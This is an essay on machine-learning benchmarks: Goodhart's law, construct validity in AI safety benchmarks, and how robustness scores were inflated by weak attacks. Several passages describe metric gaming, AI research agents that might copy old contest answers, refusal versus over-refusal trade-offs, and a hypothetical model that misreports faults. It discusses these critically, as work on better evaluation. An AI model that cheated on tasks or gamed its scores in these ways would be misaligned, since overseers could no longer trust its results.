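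They argue that the downside of shared benchmarks was a "monoculture". They searched about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, for terms associated with five families of methods, and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Work on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013. Work on the other families stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

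The count shows that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarking was the cause. Benchmarks had been spreading for 25 years by then, and for most of that time decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at different times. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to other ways of judging methods that survived alongside the benchmarks. For instance, papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows when a method learns well from little data. Tables of final accuracy later largely replaced these curves.

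Research narrowed when one family of methods turned out to improve reliably with more data and computing power. An unnamed scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding both was "the path of least resistance", because some improvement was guaranteed while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks favoured accuracy, where large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them any other way. I find no fault with this chronology, but it makes benchmarking at most a contributing cause of the narrowing.

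The choice of datasets narrowed as well. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch describes a 2021 study with Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster. They examined about 130 research communities, each working on one task, and found that usage had become more concentrated on a few datasets since 2015. Many communities preferred datasets made for a different task. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all usage. Koch thinks researchers sometimes pass over a more suitable dataset because reviewers will not recognise it, but he stresses that the study measured a risk and did not look for actual harm.

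Sparck Jones had identified another kind of narrowness in 2001, which was that DARPA's tests scored a system's output and left out the person who would use it. Suppose someone searches for documents on modern laser printing, and the fifth and tenth results contain nearly the same paragraph. The usual metric gives full credit for both, although the tenth tells the reader nothing new. The problem is worse for systems that extract facts from text, because the right answer depends on what the facts are for. An analyst who wants an alert about a company may not mind which of its names the system picks out, but the wrong name could corrupt a database. Sparck Jones proposed keeping the tests for developing a basic technology and, once it worked tolerably well, studying people using it.

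Defenders can reply that coordination requires narrowing, because researchers can compare results only if they agree to ignore most of what they might have measured. Koch himself calls benchmarking "a great way to coordinate scientists around shared problems". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related point in 2017, after two colleagues compared deep learning to alchemy. He said that keeping to methods because they have a good theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

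This reply is convincing about tasks and metrics but less so about methods, because entrants in a contest need to share a problem but not a solution. A new method will usually lose at first to one that thousands of people have tuned, and if reviewers accept only winners, few people will keep working on it. For this reason, Kutz and colleagues, who strongly support the framework, say they do not want their scores to disqualify papers. The damage from neglecting other methods is hard to estimate, since nobody knows what they would have achieved, but editors and funders could reduce it without giving up shared tests.

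### Goodhart's law and automated researchers

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a system's score is $q + g$, where $q$ is its real quality and $g$ is anything that raises the score without improving the system. If the two vary independently among the candidate systems, with normal distributions and standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_g$, then a system that scores $d$ points above average is really better by, on average,

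$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

Early on, candidates differ a lot in quality. With $\sigma_q = 3$ and $\sigma_g = 1$, a lead of 5 points represents 4.5 points of real improvement. Once everyone has adopted the obvious improvements, $\sigma_q$ may fall to 1, and the same lead then represents only 2.5 points. An unchanged metric can therefore be a good guide for years and then become a poor one.

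Competitors can also search for $g$, and the long-range score in the Lorenz contest shows how. Nobody can predict the exact state of a chaotic system far in the future, so the organisers scored only the distributions of the predicted $x$, $y$ and $z$ values over the last 500 steps. They compared a histogram for each variable and ignored the order of the values. Lu noticed this, generated values with suitable distributions and shuffled each variable separately. The resulting forecast jumps about in a way that no Lorenz system could, but it scored better than a realistic one.

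Lu describes the trick openly and lists "Exploit what the metric ignores" as one of the contest's lessons. The trick added a little under one point, and most of the entry's improvement came from legitimate modelling, but it worked even though the scorer was neutral and used hidden data. Hidden data stop competitors from memorising answers, but they don't protect against a metric that leaves out something important. Comparing each value with the next would probably have caught this trick.

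Li's last improvements are closer to adaptive overfitting. Li blended two forecasts for the first 20 steps of one task and kept increasing the weight on the better one, from 1.15 to 1.95, as the leaderboard score rose by a total of 0.04 points. A weight above 1 apparently means extrapolating beyond the better forecast.

AI agents can now do this kind of work quickly and cheaply. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an agent's results on past Kaggle contests. The agent reached medal standard in a whale-call detection contest after about seven minutes, at a listed cost of $1.50, and in a school essay grading contest after 76 minutes, for $0.67. Because these contests are old, the training data of the models behind such agents may include published solutions. The low cost matters whether or not that explains the results. Researchers overfitted ImageNet and Kaggle very little, partly because they made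 limited use of each score, whereas an agent can try thousands of variations overnight and use every result.

DrivenData, which hosts such contests, reports in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* that agents often overfit the training data without detecting it. They produce many versions of a model, then submit one that scores very well on the training data but worse on the leaderboard. A referee with hidden data catches this mistake, and so becomes more valuable when research is automated.

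Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. For instance, an agent might find the answers to an old contest online and copy them instead of building a model.

Even a low rate of cheating could be a problem for hill climbing, because researchers keep whichever run scores highest. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent attempts at a research task, with a 1% chance of cheating on each, and a run that cheats always outscores an honest one. The chance that the best result comes from cheating is then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With a 4% chance of cheating on each attempt, it rises to 98%. Some cheats would fail or be obvious, so this example is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

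A referee who sees only predictions would miss many such cases. Kutz and colleagues plan to make every team publish code that reproduces its result. According to CTF4Science, the project's website, the organisers of the nuclear contest will also rerun the leading entries on their own hardware, under conditions the entrants have not seen, and use those scores for the final ranking.

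## The case for benchmarks in AI safety and the question of what a score measures

Rerunning an entry on fresh data shows whether its score is genuine, but not whether the score measures anything worth improving. The second question matters most for the fifth premise, that research on robustness and interpretability is similar enough to speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision for a common task to work there too. Robustness and interpretability are part of AI safety, the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and advocates have mostly made the argument for AI safety as a whole.

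### Why advocates want more benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which its director Dan Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside in 2022, starts from the view that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants researchers to take up a neglected problem should first define a metric for it. A metric turns a large, vague worry into a problem a small group can work on, and it lets small gains accumulate, as they did in speech recognition.

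Much of the advice is about getting researchers to use the benchmark. It should have a standard metric, a clear floor and ceiling, and software that people can run without training. Early scores should be low, so that researchers see room for improvement. Its makers should report one overall number, even if the categories behind it are very different, because people won't remember eight separate scores. They should also include enough test items to detect a gain of 1%, which usually means a few thousand.

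A few thousand test items may be too few to distinguish a small gain from chance. On 3,000 items, a gain of one percentage point is a lead of 30 items. That lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if only one of the two systems is right on 100 of the items, but not if that is true of 300.

The Center for AI Safety also advises against using people to score entries. Human scoring is expensive, and Hendrycks and Woodside think that needing it suggests nobody has a well-formed idea of good performance. They may be right, but the lack of a clear idea is a poor reason to leave people out. Translation researchers had no agreed definition of quality either, and they still needed human readers to catch BLEU's mistakes.

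Another argument is that datasets stay useful longer than methods. Someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still applies, because deep learning replaced most of the methods of the time. A dataset from then might have remained useful, as ImageNet did. This argument is weaker now that benchmarks become obsolete much faster.

In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) argued that benchmarks were still rare in AI safety and that making them should be a high priority. They would help the field track its progress and direct resources to the most productive work. They would also give researchers, especially in China, a professional reason to work on safety, and give auditors and regulators a basis for their work. Duan doubted that enough good benchmarks would appear without deliberate effort.

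In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. It attracted nearly a hundred submissions, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, and eight won prizes.

### Attracting researchers to the right problem

Safety benchmarks are no longer rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them, which is not intended as a complete list. The question now is what this work is improving.

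Advocates claim that benchmarks attract researchers, and that they attract them to the problem the benchmark's makers had in mind. The history of speech recognition and computer vision supports the first claim. The second is open to doubt, because a leaderboard rewards whatever raises the score, regardless of what the benchmark is called.

Tests of refusal, for example, give a model credit for turning down harmful requests, and a model can do well on them by turning down a great deal. Benchmark makers therefore introduced tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for rejecting harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on both kinds of test and found a strong tendency for models that did better on refusal to do worse on over-refusal. With only the refusal tests, researchers could report steady progress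 on safety while making their models less useful. Most people would want a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and neither kind of test measures that on its own.

### Construct validity, from psychology to machine learning

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the committee's four types of validity.

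Predictive and concurrent validity both need a *criterion*, an independent measure of what the tester cares about. To check predictive validity, an employer might compare applicants' scores on a sales aptitude test with their sales a year later. To check concurrent validity, the employer might compare current staff's scores with their present sales. A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the subject, as when a spelling test draws on the whole syllabus. Construct validity is for traits such as anxiety, for which no single criterion is adequate.

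Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to establish it by working out what else should be true if the test measures the trait. They called this web of predictions a nomological network, and Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network* that "nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful". For instance, a test of anxiety should give higher scores before an examination than after it. If the prediction fails, the test or the theory of anxiety may be wrong, and the result alone cannot show which.

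Speech recognition largely avoided the problem of what a score measures, because a system's output can be checked against a correct transcript. Translation had a weaker criterion in human judgement. A trait like honesty in a language model is closer to anxiety in people, which has no clear criterion to check a score against.

Later psychologists made part of this idea easier to test. Two tests of the same trait should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more than tests of different traits do (*discriminant validity*). The simplest mathematical version, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is a latent factor model, which treats each score as the sum of a hidden trait and some error. Adding a term for the format of the test shows what can go wrong:

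$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j c_i + \mu_j m_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, $c_i$ is the trait, $m_i$ is the model's skill with the format, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\mu_j$ give the influence of the trait and the format. Suppose that these parts are uncorrelated, that scores, traits and format skills each have a variance of 1, and that every test has $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.7$. Two honesty tests in different formats then correlate at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. An honesty test and a test of an unrelated trait correlate at $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ if both are multiple-choice.

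Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in real benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Philosophers of measurement disagree about what makes a test valid. On one account, the trait a test is meant to measure must exist and cause the scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this standard to HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, so it first examines whether a general tendency to decline harmful requests exists. On the other account, developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion and not another.

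Kane's account is easier to apply to a benchmark that people use for several purposes, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) considers GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but is more cautious about reading the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's account to machine learning. They divide the reasoning from a score to a practical decision into steps, each with its own conditions. The first step is the inference from a held-out test to new items of the same kind.

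| Step | Conclusion | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new items of the same kind | The test items are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant tests | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
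| Conceptualisation | It is good at the task in general | The test captures the essentials of the task, the data cover its varieties, and the metric reflects success |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

They add a further step for claims that no method could do better, which they needed for the Fragile Families results. Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, since the whole argument fails if any one step does.

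Suppose a developer builds a test of honesty from 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each has one true answer and three popular misconceptions, and the score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Model A scores 90% and model B 80%. The developer concludes that A is more honest and assigns it to report faults in the company's other AI systems.

The generalisation step fails if A's training data included the questions. It can also fail if the developer wrote the 2,000 questions by rewording 100 facts. If a model gets all the versions of a fact right or all of them wrong, the test has only 100 independent items, and the standard error of A's score is 3 points instead of 0.7.

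Extrapolation fails if A loses its lead when it has to answer the same questions in its own words. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests are easy to score but rarely resemble real use and are open to gaming. For example, the wrong answers might be shorter than the true ones, so a model could score well by picking longer answers. In Desai and colleagues' data, one multiple-choice refusal test produced a ranking of models closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from free-answer refusal tests.

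The biggest problem is with conceptualisation, because honesty is roughly a matter of saying what you believe, whereas the test checks whether the chosen answer is true. A model may repeat a misconception it absorbed in training without being deceptive. It may also pick every true answer and still mislead a user about its own mistakes. The test has no questions about flattery, omissions or unfinished work.

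Its metric also rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60% of the questions. One declines to answer the rest and scores 60%. The other guesses among the four options and scores about 70%. The test ranks the guesser higher, although most people would call the other model more honest.

Real benchmarks can fail in this way too. For example, one question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

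Even a good measure of honesty might not justify the developer's decision. Suppose A misreports 10% of faults and B 20%, but one in ten of A's errors conceals something dangerous, compared with one in fifty of B's. A then conceals a danger in 1% of cases and B in 0.4%, so B is the safer choice even though it misreports more faults.

The right decision also depends on who is making it. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of teenagers' conversations with chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A regulator deciding which model to examine first may want the burden, but a school choosing between the two needs the rate. Neither should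 rely heavily on these figures, because another language model graded the responses and the researchers checked only 30 of its judgements against an expert's (the model and the expert agreed on 77%).

The developer could still draw the narrower conclusion that A picks true answers to questions of this kind more often than B does. That may be worth knowing, but people who see a leaderboard headed "honesty" will think A is more honest than B.

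### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,189, then a language model to screen out most of those. Finally, 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models.

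About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions or values, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

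The choice of questions can distort a benchmark score in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages describe what people wrote in their articles, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The reviewers also had to use judgement. In a sample of 46 articles that were each coded by two reviewers, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it is hard to misjudge whether an article includes a significance test, and the 16.0% is a poor result for a field that ranks models by small differences.

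Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for those that introduced a safety benchmark, and coded them in batches until they found no new patterns. They reached that point after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure.

| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only known risks, with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
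| Tests single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Specifies which risks it does not cover | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justifies its severity scale in a principled way | 14 | 7% |

They treat the counts as indicative, which seems right for a sample chosen this way. Not every row is a defect. ImageNet, for example, used a pass-or-fail metric and ranked models well. But mistaking one breed of dog for another is about equally serious each time, while unsafe answers vary from tasteless to lethal.

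Pass rates also don't reflect how often a danger arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of real requests. If a model refuses 98% of one kind of harmful request, which makes up one request in 100, it complies with two such requests in every 10,000 it receives. If it refuses only 80% of another kind, which makes up one request in 10,000, it complies with two in every 100,000, a tenth as often despite the lower refusal rate.

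### Four questions for any field

The earlier cases and this theory suggest four things to ask before expecting a common task to work in a new field:

1. Is there a ground truth, or at least an outside judgement, to check the metric against?
2. Can the scoring be automatic and the test data withheld?
3. Do the test cases stay representative of the problem?
4. Do rankings on the test carry over to use?

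The ground truth for safety benchmarks is often hard to define. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop these benchmarks, points out that the benchmarks measure something normative and dependent on context, whereas the right answer on a test of ability may be easier to define. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how much this can affect scores. They took five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies, and scored 13 models' answers to each set of prompts with all five scoring methods. The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Both interpretations of "unsafe" are defensible, but a developer could choose the one that gave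 the result it wanted.

A language model can apply either rule automatically, which makes it easy to keep improving a system against the score even when it is unclear what the score measures. Results varied more when the scorer changed than when the prompts changed (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive, given the small sample. Withholding the data is a separate organisational matter. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items back, because a public benchmark can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith.

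Advice conflicts on how to keep tests representative. The Center for AI Safety wants benchmarks that never need updating, so that scores remain comparable over time. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to change with events and with advice from the people whom AI systems affect. Speech recognition benefited from a stable test, since the errors on one old set of telephone calls showed nearly two decades of progress. But unlike telephone callers, who did not change how they spoke in response to better recognisers, people who want to misuse a model respond to its defences, so a fixed list of their old tricks soon goes out of date.

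Rankings held up best on ImageNet, and Hardt's defence of benchmarks depends on them, but they are less dependable in AI safety. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on different tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content were often weakly, and sometimes inversely, related. They caution that such concepts may have several independent parts. If so, weak agreement need not mean that the tests are bad, but no single ranking could represent the concept.

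The safest and least safe models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study mostly kept their ranks when the prompts or scorer changed, but one model in the middle moved nine places out of 13. A buyer could use such tests to avoid the worst models, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

Agreement between tests is also only indirect evidence on the last question. To answer it directly, researchers would need to compare scores with what happens when people use the systems. Yu and colleagues found few attempts to tie scores to outside measures. They single out MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark that links its fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance.

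## Why robustness is hard to score

Robustness to small changes in an image has a more exact definition than most properties that safety researchers try to score. Research on it took off in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network could misclassify a photograph after changes too slight for people to see. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an *adversarial example*. Adding a few faint speckles to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so the original label still serves as ground truth and a program can check the answer. Some published robustness scores were nevertheless more than 30 percentage points too high, although in these respects robustness looks as well suited to a common task as speech recognition was.

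### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

A *threat model* states what an attacker knows and is allowed to do. In the standard one for images, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change every pixel, as long as the total change $\delta$ stays within a size limit $\varepsilon$. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right whichever permitted change the attacker makes:

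$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the minimum selects the worst permitted change. An image therefore scores 1 only if the classifier is right about every permitted version of it.

The most common measure of the size of a change to an image, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up or down by as many as 8 steps, it has 17 possible values, so one photograph has $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, or about $10^{3780}$.

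Nobody can check every possible change to an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an *attack*, a program that searches for a change that makes the classifier mislabel the image. If the attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be no such change, or the search may have missed it. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

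Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 unaltered images in a test set. A weak attack causes errors on 300 of those 900, leaving 600 correct, so the robust accuracy appears to be 60%. A stronger attack causes errors on 850, and the score drops to 5% even though the classifier has not changed. Its true robust accuracy is at most 5% and may be zero, because a still better attack might cause errors on the last 50 images.

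A larger test set, the usual remedy for an unreliable score, does not help here because the error comes from the search. A weak attack would miss the same kinds of change on a million images. The 60% looks precise by ordinary statistics, with a standard error of only about 1.5 points, but that figure does not include the error from the search.

Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

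Some researchers instead prove that no permitted change can fool the classifier on a given image. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a small network for which the two nearly meet. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most classifiers, the provable figure is far too low to be useful, so the field relies on attacks.

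### Defences that failed under better tests

Most attacks on image classifiers use the *gradient*, which indicates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. These attacks change the image in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the error. A defence can stop this from working without making the classifier any more robust, for instance by rounding the pixel values so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The damaging changes still exist, but the attacks can no longer use the gradient to find them.

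Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for obfuscated gradients in nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of the nine relied on them. By adjusting their attacks to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%. The developers had also reported 80% when they combined the encoding with *adversarial training*, which trains the classifier to label altered images correctly. The new attack reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved alone. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had dismissed a stronger test as computationally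 impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Both defences that did not obscure their gradients used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims. One of them had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack, because its developers had run a strong attack themselves. On a leaderboard of self-reported scores, it would have ranked well below thermometer encoding, which claimed 50% under a looser limit on perturbation size but had no robustness. Self-scoring therefore does more harm in robustness research than on ImageNet. The less effort developers put into testing a defence, the better their result looks, whereas on ImageNet a careless researcher and a careful one would compute the same accuracy from the same predictions.

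Researchers agreed on a remedy, *adaptive evaluation*, in which someone who knows exactly how a defence works designs an attack against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences that illustrated different ideas and defeated every one, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Most gave no more protection than the baseline model they were meant to improve.

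Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, but this does not estimate the failure rate across the field, because they picked the defences for variety. They did not pick them for being easy to break, however, and they used well-known tools. The developers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. No single attack would have defeated all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

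Rules for good testing did not solve the problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obscured gradients, such as an attack that ignores the gradient doing better than one that uses it, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the checklist can catch careless tests, but that a defence can pass it and still be unsound.

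### A standard attack and an independent scorer

If adaptive evaluation takes an expert's time for every defence, a field with thousands of papers needs a first check that takes less effort. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provided one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defence's developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Three of the attacks use gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses random search, which still works when the gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

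AutoAttack gave a lower robustness score than the developers' own evaluations for all but one of 49 published classifiers that did not use randomness, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The score was more than 10 points lower for 13 of the classifiers and more than 30 points lower for eight.

The ranking changed as much as the scores. Croce and Hein list 25 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 with the standard limit of 8 steps. The table below shows the five with the highest self-reported scores.

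| Rank by developers' score | Developers' score | AutoAttack score | Rank by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, every model's score fell by a similar amount, so the ranking survived. Robustness scores fall less evenly. A better attack lowers some by 3 points and others by 40, depending on how far the original test fell short. Anyone who chose a method to build on from the published robustness ranking would probably have chosen badly.

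Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. To join the leaderboard, developers must publish a paper and share the trained classifier, and the organisers run the attacks themselves. This restores the independent scorer from Donoho's definition, although the test images are public. The organisers also exclude three types of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness: classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers that behave randomly, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image. They acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard by excluding good ideas of these types, but they preferred a reliable score to accepting every type of defence.

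The leaderboard ranks defences by the lowest score that any known attack has achieved, which is listed in a separate column, so AutoAttack's result is not final. AutoAttack also issues a warning when its random search does noticeably better than its gradient-based attacks. For example, a defence called k-Winners-Take-All had a reported score of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50% and raised the warning, and a simple follow-up attack reduced it to 7.40%.

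Once the field had a trustworthy scorer, it made the gradual progress that defenders of the common task framework would predict. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result from each year with a new record, using RobustBench's scores from April 2026.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
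| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

An undefended network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years, mostly through improvements to adversarial training, larger networks and more training data. The model that set the 2024 record was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. This hill climbing resembles that in speech recognition, and it probably could not have happened if the published ranking had been mostly wrong.

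Progress then seems to have stalled. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no entry from 2025 or 2026, and the best classifier still failed on about a quarter of the images under changes of at most 8 steps. One reason may be that many researchers had moved on to language models.

Defending a classifier also tends to make it less accurate on unaltered images, which the headline score leaves out. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The defended classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on these images, depending on the dataset and the type of change they were defended against. For CIFAR-10 with the usual limit on the size of the change, the average gap was 7.6 points. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but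 on CIFAR-10 the exact matches gave a similar result.

### Does the size limit match any real threat?

A reliable score for robust accuracy could still measure the wrong thing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the security problems that papers on small input changes cited as their motivation. In a common example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Spammers who send images design the whole image themselves, so they have no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, but found no compelling example.

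The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes hardly any visible difference, but it changes many colour values a lot and usually breaks the limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST's handwritten digits, one that nobody had broken within its size limit. They changed only background pixels, as much as they liked, so every digit stayed readable, but the defence got none of the images right.

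A better robustness score does not always mean better security. An attacker who can choose the image may only need to submit unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. The 2018 record holder on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered photographs, compared with 5.2% for an undefended network, so this attacker would fool the defended network more easily.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers who respect the size limit. A defended classifier with ordinary accuracy $a_d$ and robust accuracy $r_d$ makes fewer mistakes than an undefended one with ordinary accuracy $a_u$ and robust accuracy zero when

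$$p > \frac{a_u - a_d}{(a_u - a_d) + r_d}$$

For the 2018 record holder, this threshold is 7.64 / (7.64 + 44.04), or about 15% of inputs. For the 2024 record holder, it is 1.5%. On this calculation, the leaderboard recorded progress that could benefit users, since defence became worthwhile at a tenth of the former rate of attack. But the formula weights all mistakes equally, and the newer classifier is a larger network trained on far more data. The formula also assumes that attackers obey the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues dispute.

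Carlini and colleagues accept that the threat model is "highly limited" and still defend it. Because the rules are precise, researchers can test claims and show that some are false. They also argue that a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. This is convincing whenever the realistic attacker can do everything the restricted one can. A low score is then strong evidence of weakness, but researchers can infer little about robustness from a high one.

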